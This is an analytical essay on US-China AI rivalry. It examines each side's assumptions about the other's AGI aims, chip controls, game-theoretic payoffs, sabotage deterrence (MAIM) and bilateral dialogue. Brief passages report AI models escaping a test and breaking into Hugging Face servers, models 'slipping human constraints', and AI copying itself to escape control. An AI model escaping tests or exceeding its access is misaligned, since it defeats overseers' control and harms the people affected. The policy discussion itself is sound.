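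*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), another RAND paper, proposes that American agencies combine precise questions and numerical probabilities with red teams and their other techniques. It does not test the proposal. But if analysts had to write a forecast such as "a 10 per cent chance by June" before and after a role play, their agency would eventually learn whether the role play had made their forecasts more accurate.

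## What Americans assume about China's reasons for pursuing AGI

Many American officials and AI developers believe that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. China's leaders certainly want their country to be strong in AI, but there is much less evidence that they expect AGI to decide the balance of power. The usual reply, that China only cares about using AI in its factories, has also become hard to defend in 2026.

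Nobody can yet settle the question by looking at how events turned out or by interviewing retired officials, as Hines did in Moscow. Outsiders rely on plans, speeches, leaked remarks and purchases, most of which fit more than one explanation.

### Four beliefs about the race

An American who says that China is racing to AGI may believe any of the following:

- Beijing sees AGI as a finish line, so what matters is who crosses it first.
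- Beijing expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.
- China is taking the same route as American companies, which is recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round.
- China will race whatever Washington does, so American restraint would only give it the lead.

Any of these assumptions could be true without the others. A government might badly want AGI for economic growth without expecting to dominate anyone with it. Its companies might automate their own research to save money, even if no official had decided to race. A government that did expect AGI to bring dominance might still prefer that nobody had AGI.

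In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The comparison is awkward because the Americans spent most of the original project racing a rival that had dropped out. Scientists had pressed for the project because they feared that German physicists, who knew the same science, were building a bomb too. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, but Allied investigators found this out only in late 1944. The project may still have been a sensible precaution, since nobody in Washington could be sure that Germany had stopped.

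### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most careful recent statement of the race view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that computer chips are the most important ingredient of advanced AI and that China is badly short of them. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better methods. As AI models do more of the research that produces their successors, a lead in chips will become a growing lead in methods.

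When Anthropic published the paper in May, it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington ended chip smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from using foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

Anthropic doesn't make all four assumptions. It writes that calling the competition a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". Much of its argument also doesn't depend on what Beijing thinks about AGI. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese state would have had first use of it, even if no official in Beijing had ever heard of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). The Communist Party already uses AI for censorship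 and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and its army buys commercial models to coordinate drones. This argument is about capabilities, which Kent and Heuer both thought easier to judge than intentions.

Anthropic describes the Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on AI and chips. But a government that only wanted better factories and independence from American suppliers would have spent the money too. Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety, a prediction that depends more heavily on China's intentions. That might happen, but Jervis's work on deterrence suggests that a government two years behind in a technology its rival calls decisive may instead conclude that slowing down is too risky.

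Anthropic's best answer is that a close race would be worse, because companies with a rival just behind them would hurry their releases and governments would be afraid to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A comfortable lead would give American companies time to be careful, but they would have to use it that way. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it would benefit if its advice were followed.

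ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to Anthropic's deadline for transformative AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the company's new paper puts transformative AI in 2028. A slip of a year or two is a minor error, but the date matters to the case for cutting off a rival's chips. That policy looks better if the contest will last two years than if it will last decades, which would give the rival time to build its own chips.

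### What Beijing pays for

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes that Chinese developers have other priorities: getting more out of fewer chips, giving their models away so that people will build on them, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. He finds less talk of AGI as a turning point in history, although he names two exceptions, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba.

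The government's AI Plus policy, which covers science, manufacturing, education and health care, fits this description. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials can meet those targets with today's models, and the targets don't reward anyone for building the world's most capable model.

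Chinese companies may say they have different goals from American ones partly because they can't afford to pursue the same ones. Chan reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year, which no Chinese company can match.

Beijing's treatment of imported chips is better evidence, because Beijing had a choice. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, the Chinese government limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the contest within two or three years would presumably have taken every chip it could get. The limits are therefore evidence against a belief in a short sprint, but weaker evidence against a belief in a long race, for which China would want its own chip industry. Beijing may also have known that Chinese companies had other sources of chips. Anthropic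 cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2025 that Beijing has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how the economy was doing and how far behind it thought China was. If they are right, Chinese policy depends partly on what the Americans are doing.

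Some Party writers have rejected the American idea of AGI outright. In *The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?*, published in a Party theory journal in June, Yang Jianlei (2026) called AI a new tool of production and said that people don't really want it to be another mind. He hoped the shortage of chips would free China from the Western habit of simply piling up computing power. He also acknowledged that China has mostly followed others, and he wanted it to lead.

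### AGI with a body

Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many of the Chinese who do want AGI have something other than the American kind in mind, though an American might assume otherwise. The dominant theory in the United States is that AI will learn to write code and do research well enough to improve itself, with little need for anything outside the data centre. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as the target for AI that can build its own next generation.

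Qian finds a different loop in the statements of Chinese founders and scientists. A model learns from images and sound as well as text, then learns to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. Engineers put it in a robot, and the results of the robot's actions go back into training. Alibaba's Wu argues that a model trained only on existing data can't get beyond what people have already expressed, so it needs experience of its own. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese robotics research at Tsinghua University, thinks intelligence can't be separated from a body and its surroundings.

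This loop is slower than the American one, because robots have to be built and they break. It also suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian makes the same point about the American theory, which suits a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing. Each side seems to have concluded that AGI depends on the resources it already has. An American who attributes the software theory to Beijing is therefore projecting a belief that partly reflects American advantages.

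Qian doesn't find this reassuring, because Chinese laboratories are automating AI research anyway. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Both had practical reasons for doing this and didn't need a theory of AGI. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so an analyst who searched Chinese documents for American vocabulary would have missed them.

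### "China doesn't care about AGI"

For several years, many Americans who disliked talk of a race believed that Beijing had no great interest in AGI, and they had good Chinese sources for this view. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* cites Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organization Concordia AI in Beijing and described a research community more interested in useful applications than in AGI timelines or intelligence explosions. Such information can go out of date, as Israeli analysts' well-sourced information from Egypt did before the 1973 war.

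In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. When the government used the same Chinese term in 2017, it could be read as general-purpose AI. That reading is hard to defend now because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. Still, "explore" is a mild verb for a Chinese plan, and the executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

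The idea that AGI must perceive and act in the physical world has reached China's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds this view, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping in April 2025. Party journals also publish urgent articles about AI in general. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, place China in the first tier of AI powers and at a critical window. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, calls faster AI development a strategic question for the country. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The regulators may have been worried about misuse or started to see the models as strategic assets.

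Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks are the most direct evidence of what a Chinese AI company wants. He met DeepSeek's investors for four hours in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates selected answers. Liang hasn't confirmed the remarks, but he seems to have been angry about the leak. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral. A state-owned outlet also attributed the remarks to him, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

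Nearly all of Liang's plan for reaching AGI could have come from an engineer in San Francisco. In the transcript, he says that each DeepSeek model should above all help the company build the next one, because "that's the fastest route to AGI". He thinks the coding agent matters most for now. He expects robots eventually, but according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* he called models of the physical world "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, since AI that improves itself can work out robotics later.

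DeepSeek isn't alone. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Qian's account of AGI through robotics therefore describes one important school of Chinese thought, and taking it for the Chinese view would again treat China as uniform.

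Liang disagrees with the race view that AGI has a finish line. He told investors that it has "no critical point", although progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. ChinaTalk's writers thought he didn't sound like a man racing against time. But he was raising money, so he had reason to sound both ambitious and calm.

A company's aims aren't its government's, and Americans would find it odd if an analyst in Beijing inferred the White House's intentions from a leaked call with Altman's investors. Liang complained that the government wouldn't give him any money, although TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported in May that a state-backed chip fund was due to join his funding round. Anyone who asks "does China want AGI?" is treating the Politburo, the ministries, the universities and a few competing companies as one decision-maker, which is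 the rational-actor assumption again.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, handles this better than most. It looks at China's pursuit of AGI from four perspectives and concludes that the truth is probably a messy, still-developing mix of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" there that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because the country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. If Chinese officials agree, they could want AGI very much without feeling any need to get it first.

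### What safety advocates hear

Americans who fear that AI will escape human control can also project their own thinking onto Beijing. They would like Beijing to share their fear, and they tend to expect that if it does, it will conclude, as they do, that everyone should slow down.

MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collects Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The best of them comes from Xi, who said at a conference in Shanghai in July that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Readers of a collection of encouraging statements can't see what else was there, which is also the weakness of a collection of failed estimates. In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary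 on *Qiushi*'s website explained that speed without stability is reckless and stability without speed is stagnation.

The fear did not come to China from the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces it among leading Chinese scientists to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how a self-improving AGI could set off an intelligence explosion. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to go a little slower and make AI safe than to rush humanity into ruin. China Daily published the interview in English as "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

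Zeng is a scientist, and a newspaper can print a warning that the government doesn't intend to act on. The more important test came on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay warns that advanced models already show signs of slipping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

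An advocate who predicted that the Party would one day print such a sentence was right. But the sentence comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then spends much longer on poor countries' lack of access to AI and the slowness of international rule-making, and blames unilateral export controls for destroying trust. Jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

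Other official writing supports this. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of the company Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that loss of control was a real risk. He blamed America's market-led approach and said that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. In September China's minister of state security listed six main risks of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of them was a threat to the security of the political regime. A Party official who wants to keep AI under control may be thinking of what a chatbot tells people about their government as well as of a model that copies itself to another server.

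Chinese leaders could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want to build it quickly. American companies have done both for years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. These preparations make talks on monitoring and emergency response look promising, but they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept a pause and almost no evidence that it would pause alone.

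### What each mistake would cost

Whether Washington should care about any of this depends on whether it would change what China does. Suppose each government can either race or hold back, and consider two ways in which Beijing might rank the results, with 4 the best:

| Outcome | Beijing mainly wants to win | Beijing mainly wants not to lose |
|---|---|---|
| China races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
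| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| China holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

If China mainly wants to win, it will race whatever the United States does or promises. Racing gives China a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the United States races.

The other ranking only swaps the top two outcomes, but it makes Beijing's choice depend on what it expects from Washington. Let *p* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the Americans will hold back. Then:

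Holding back: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better when 1 + 3*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* is above one half. If Beijing puts *p* at 20 per cent, racing is worth 2.2 and holding back is worth 1.6. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing is worth 2.6.

At 20 per cent, then, both kinds of government race. If an American cites Chinese data centres and chip subsidies as proof that Beijing will race whatever happens, that evidence fits either ranking equally well, as did the Soviet shelters that Team B counted. Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow down in September also fits either ranking. The best-known call came from Anthropic's chief executive, and the American government hadn't offered to hold back, so a Beijing that only wanted to avoid losing would have refused too.

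Suppose Washington itself has the second ranking and moves first while Beijing watches. If Washington holds back and Beijing wants victory, Washington gets 1 when it could have had 2 by racing. If Washington races and Beijing would have followed its example by holding back, both get 2 when they could have had 4. Washington therefore loses twice as much by wrongly suspecting Beijing as by wrongly trusting it, and it should hold back if it sees more than a one in three chance that Beijing will follow.

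People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage will object that being left behind is far worse than a 1. They are right that the result depends on this. Here is the chance of Chinese restraint that Washington would need under different views of the stakes, with joint restraint always worth 4:

| If Washington thinks that | Holding back alone | Both racing | Chance it needs that China will follow |
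|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the lead is unpleasant | 1 | 2 | 33 per cent |
| Losing the lead is a disaster | −20 | 2 | 92 per cent |
| Losing is a disaster and racing is dangerous | −20 | −5 | 63 per cent |

Much of the argument about China's motives is probably about how dangerous AI is. Two Americans could agree completely about Beijing, including on a 70 per cent chance that it would follow the United States, and still disagree about policy because one of them thinks the race itself could end in catastrophe.

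Safety advocates can also project their own preferences onto Beijing. Someone who thinks a joint race would probably kill everyone would rather hold back alone than take part in one. If Beijing shared that preference, it would hold back whatever Washington did, and nothing in its conduct so far looks like that.

Real governments have more than two choices. Washington could offer a limited step that inspectors can check, such as a short pause in one kind of training, and would lose little if Beijing didn't match it. Beijing's response would also provide evidence about its motives that the present race can't, because Beijing has a reason to match the step only if its aim is to avoid losing. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after meeting Xi in November could be a start, but neither government has published enough detail to tell.

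### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, they argued, neither will try, so keeping the peace doesn't require trust. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the AI powers.

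The threat of Chinese sabotage exists only if Beijing shares the American view of the stakes. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 per cent chance that an American project will produce superintelligence, and rate the harm to China at 100 because they expect to be dominated. The expected harm is 30, so they would accept 20 in harm from American retaliation to stop the project. If they expect powerful AI to spread gradually through the economy, as in CNAS's more sober account, they might rate the harm at 20. The expected harm is then only 6, so they would leave the project alone. In that case, Americans could not count on Chinese sabotage to restrain their own companies.

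The mistake is more dangerous in the other direction. Washington might threaten a Chinese data centre because it thinks the engineers there are close to superintelligence. If Chinese officials see the data centre as a place to train factory robots, they will think the United States is preparing to attack their economy, rather than enforcing a rule that both sides understand.

In a 2025 commentary, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller criticized the proposal's comparison with nuclear deterrence as misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate if its enemy attacks, but under MAIM it has to strike first, against a nuclear power that hasn't attacked anyone, to stop that power from building something. That is closer to a preventive war, and a government would have to be very sure of the danger before starting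 one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recognised that misunderstanding could be fatal. They recommended that governments make clear in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. Clear warnings would help, but the two sides would first have to agree on what they were looking for. CNAS points out that it may be impossible to observe the moment when AGI arrives, and Liang doesn't think there will be such a moment. Washington could draw the line at AI that does AI research, but MiniMax says AI was already writing most of the company's new code in February.

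## What Chinese analysts and officials assume about American aims in AI

Chinese officials mostly see American AI policy as an attempt to hold China back. They have good evidence for this on chips, because three American administrations in a row have restricted what China can buy. They have weaker grounds for treating American warnings about uncontrollable AI as part of the same effort.

There is only a little evidence of mirror imaging in all this. The best-informed Chinese scholars describe a divided United States that works quite differently from China. Officials rarely explain in public how they think Washington makes decisions, and company leaders say almost nothing about it.

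### Three administrations, one competitor

Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all assumed that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. Cai described how their policies differed in an August interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). In his first term, Trump restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. Biden's officials asked what limits a country's AI, and restricted advanced chips, then more chipmaking equipment, software tools and high-bandwidth memory. In his second term, Trump has also tried to get other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

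Cai talked about competition and restriction, while her interviewer spoke of a campaign to "hem in" Chinese industry. "Containment" is a stronger charge than hers, because a government can want to stay ahead in AI without wanting to stop its rival from growing richer.

Cai's account is close to what American leaders say about themselves. On 13 September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Cai could have concluded from such statements that Washington wants to win, without assuming that it reasons as she does.

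She is less convincing when she says that Washington most fears a world in which developers build on freely available models instead of closed American ones. Some Americans do worry about this, but it is also the contest in which Chinese companies are strongest. In the same interview she said that American defence and intelligence agencies concentrate on worst cases and Chinese military power, which suggests that different parts of the government fear different things most.

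### The pursuit of immortality

Di Dongsheng is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to Chinese officials. In a September 2025 essay, translated in *China's AI Strategy*, he compared American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality. In his view, they expect a language model to reach sudden enlightenment and become godlike, and they fear that China will get there first. Di thought this might never happen, and that the dream mainly comforted an industry that Chinese competitors were overtaking. He expected the AI bubble to burst by about 2030.

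Rebecca Arcesati, a European analyst of Chinese technology, introduced the translation. She called the American pursuit of superintelligence "messianic" and a "costly and risky bet", which is a little stronger than Di's own wording. She also thought Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems was just as messianic.

Di came closer to the opposite of mirror imaging, which is to exaggerate how differently a rival thinks. His whole argument is that Americans are unlike Chinese. He wrote that disbelief in the divine lies deep in Chinese bones, which explains technology policy by national character, much as Western writers have explained Eastern armies. Yet he acknowledged that DeepSeek was also pursuing general-purpose AI, and American superstition can't easily explain Liang Wenfeng's plan to reach AGI through models that help build the next model.

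Di deserves credit for making testable claims. The bubble he described may still burst. But he wrote that some companies had found AI less efficient than human programmers at writing code, and within five months MiniMax reported that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code. A Chinese official who accepted the whole essay would have expected American models to disappoint.

Other scholars avoid contrasting American dreamers with Chinese pragmatists. Cai called it too binary to say that America cares only about the technology and China only about using it, and thought the two countries' approaches were converging.

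### The state security minister's essay

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and secret police agency. In April he described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). On 13 September the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published his longer essay on AI and security, which opens by calling AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers (translated by David Cowhig, 2026).

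Chen listed six kinds of risk, which Martin (2026) summarizes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes in more detail:

1. Hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes it faster and easier to find weaknesses in software and attack essential systems.
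3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets and personal data, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data abroad through foreign AI products.
4. Some countries restrict access to technology "in the name of national security", and some companies behave as monopolists.
5. AI is developing faster than the laws and ethical standards meant to govern it.
6. Algorithms increasingly help decide how accurate strikes are, and perhaps who wins battles.

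Chen named two American models under the second heading, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. He was judging capabilities, as Anthropic had in May when it considered the danger if a Chinese company had built such a model first.

Chen's phrase about national security is a judgement about intentions, since it implies that the stated reason is a pretext. He may have been drawing on experience at home. Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia chips to help its own chipmakers, so Chinese officials know that a government can restrict trade for industrial reasons. But anyone whose country was subject to the controls might suspect the same, so the phrase is weak evidence of projection.

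The same goes for what he wrote about foreign spies. He didn't mention China's own hacking, which Beijing denies. The head of a spy agency will readily assume that other countries spy too, and in this case he would be right, because American agencies do spy on China.

Chen was also writing as the head of a ministry. He called for more security reviews and a platform to monitor AI risks, which would presumably give security officials more to do. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), a French translation and commentary, points out that he followed every convention of official language. The essay is therefore good evidence of which fears the Party considers respectable, but weaker evidence of what Chen privately thinks Americans want.

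### What "fearmongering" referred to

On 12 September, the day before Chen's essay appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in AI development and wrote that it would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Chinese state media responded to the essay within a day. According to Castillo and Chan, an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" packed with provisions for containing China. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance."

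Guo's remark may have been about fear of China, or about both that fear and the fear that AI could destroy humanity. He was answering a question about an essay that described China as a danger that Washington should hold back. Western commentators, however, have taken him to be dismissing the fear of extinction. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke mentions his remark straight after American fears of extinction, and notes that Chen's essay doesn't discuss extinction.

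Judging by other Chinese statements, officials probably do not find the extinction scenario absurd. Two days before Amodei's essay, a Global Times report, which Cowhig also translated, relayed warnings from three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Cyberspace Administration said in its 2024 safety framework that nobody could rule out an AI that obtained resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In 2025 the agency added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this. The day after Chen's essay, it released another version of the framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk.

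Chinese officials can therefore accept that the danger is real and still suspect Americans of using it to their advantage. The suspicion has some basis, because Chinese companies are months behind and short of chips, and if everyone slowed down, the Americans would keep their lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety looks like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

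Amodei most likely fears both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead, and put both fears in one essay. If the first were only a pretext for holding China back, he could have asked for tighter chip controls and left American companies alone. Instead he asked for limits on his own industry too, and Trump played down the request. If Beijing notices only the fear of a Chinese lead, it may repeat the mistake of some American analysts in 1983, who were too quick to dismiss Soviet fear as propaganda.

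Some Chinese commentary goes further and denies that any of the American fear is sincere. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday*, writes that the American debate was never about the pace of development, and that every party is inventing stories about risk to gain power over the rules. Zhou seems to assume that talk of AGI must hide a practical aim, but this view isn't especially Chinese, since plenty of Americans say the same about their own AI companies. A caption on Thorbecke's column called the slogan "pace the frontier" "incredibly hollow".

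Chinese company leaders mostly stayed out of this argument, according to *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*. Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have recently talked publicly about AGI and safety testing, as Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in September. Their remarks help show what they want, but not what they think OpenAI or the White House wants. An executive in Beijing also has good reason not to contradict the Foreign Ministry.

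### Who controls the American companies?

If Chinese writers were mirror imaging, one likely mistake would be to assume that Washington directs its AI companies as Beijing can direct Chinese ones. They would then read a company's warning as a government manoeuvre and think the president could stop a laboratory with a phone call.

Chinese scholars mostly don't assume that Washington controls American companies the way Beijing controls its own. Cai described the government and Silicon Valley as dependent on each other but constantly quarrelling. She noted that Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China while Anthropic supports strict controls, and that start-ups fear safety rules only large companies could afford. She also distinguished the Commerce Department's worries from the Treasury's. Di wrote that right-wing technology investors had become Trump's main financiers and a source of senior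 officials, which in his account means business has captured the state. His view may owe something to Marxism, but it doesn't resemble how Beijing treats its own companies.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a June report from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, contains a better candidate for mirror imaging. In his chapter, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University correctly says that the American government leaves most of the work to a few large companies. But he also describes a national strategy for AGI that began under Obama in 2016 and was built on by later presidents.

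Lu oversimplifies this history. The 2016 report he cites advised that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. He also writes that Stargate, a huge data-centre project, was the cornerstone of an executive order of January 2025. But Biden signed that order on 14 January, a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, which was to use private money, at Trump's White House.

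A scholar used to five-year plans might well read a series of documents from rival presidents as a single plan, and count a private project as part of it. This reading might also be a simple mistake, since outsiders often describe another country's policy as more coherent than it is. Americans do this when they ask whether "China" wants AGI.

There is even less evidence of what officials assume. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" can now find software flaws in large numbers, without saying who controls whom. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. An official who thought this way might wonder why Washington doesn't do the same, and conclude that it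 isn't really afraid. But the suggestion is Kuo's, and it fits poorly with official frameworks that describe an AI copying itself to escape control.

### Judging Washington by its conduct

Beijing can infer from Washington's fairly consistent actions that the United States is trying to hold China back, without assuming that Americans reason as Chinese officials do. Biden's officials promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a high fence around it, and Cai points out that the range of restricted technologies kept growing.

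The controls are much better evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI than that it wants to keep China poor. Suppose an analyst in Beijing begins by thinking it equally likely that the United States wants to hold back China's whole economy or only to keep ahead in AI with military uses. He then considers three things Washington has done, with invented figures for how likely each would be under either aim:

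| What Washington did | If it wants to hold back the whole economy | If its aim is narrower | His belief in the broader aim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted the best AI chips | 95 per cent | 80 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Kept extending the restrictions | 90 per cent | 45 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Relaxed its controls on the H200 | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 49 per cent |

The third step brings him back almost to where he started. He might reject it because he thinks Washington sells chips to China only to keep China dependent on them. That suspicion has some basis, since American chip companies themselves argue that a ban would push China to make its own. But if he counts both tighter and looser controls as proof of containment, nothing Washington does with chips could change his mind. Team B treated reassuring Soviet statements in much the same way.

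Beijing may act the same way whether Washington wants only a military lead or wants to keep China poor, because a country that depends on a rival for chips has reason to make its own. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), an opinion piece in the state-run Beijing Review, describes the result as a security dilemma: American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs more restrictions. This can happen even if neither government has misread the other. Washington's aim matters more for negotiations, because it might trade away some controls if it only wanted a military lead, but not if it wanted to keep China poor.

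### Fourteen rounds of talks

Among couples, at least, asking what the other person thinks works better than imagining it. Chinese and American experts have been asking each other since October 2019, in an unofficial dialogue between the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds.

The participants spent some of that time on vocabulary and published three reports on what AI terms mean. This work is useful because Lu and Qian differ on whether China's strategic documents explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu still wrote in June that they don't, although Qian translates the March Five-Year Plan as using it.

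Xiao, who helps run the Tsinghua centre, writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns, whatever their politics. In February the two institutions discussed terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to a Tsinghua report of March 2026. At a London meeting in April, part of a separate series, Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement warning that within a year people with little technical skill might be able to use some hacking methods that only states have now (Tsinghua Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026).

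These results are encouraging, but the participants had chosen to attend and don't make policy. They also agreed most easily about criminals and accidents, where neither country has to trust the other's aims. After 14 rounds, Xiao was still asking Washington to stop viewing everything through "technological containment", so the talks evidently haven't settled what each government is trying to do. The centre's own report also included Lu's tidy history despite the talks.

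### The government channel

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. No further official AI talks took place until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

The two sides have since described it differently. In mid-September, trade officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. According to Paraná, American officials said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, which might include a way to contact each other about serious AI incidents. In his account of the 23–25 September summit, which follows Chinese phrasing, the two presidents said their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", and agreed to make good use of AI dialogue and prevent the misuse and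 abuse of AI.

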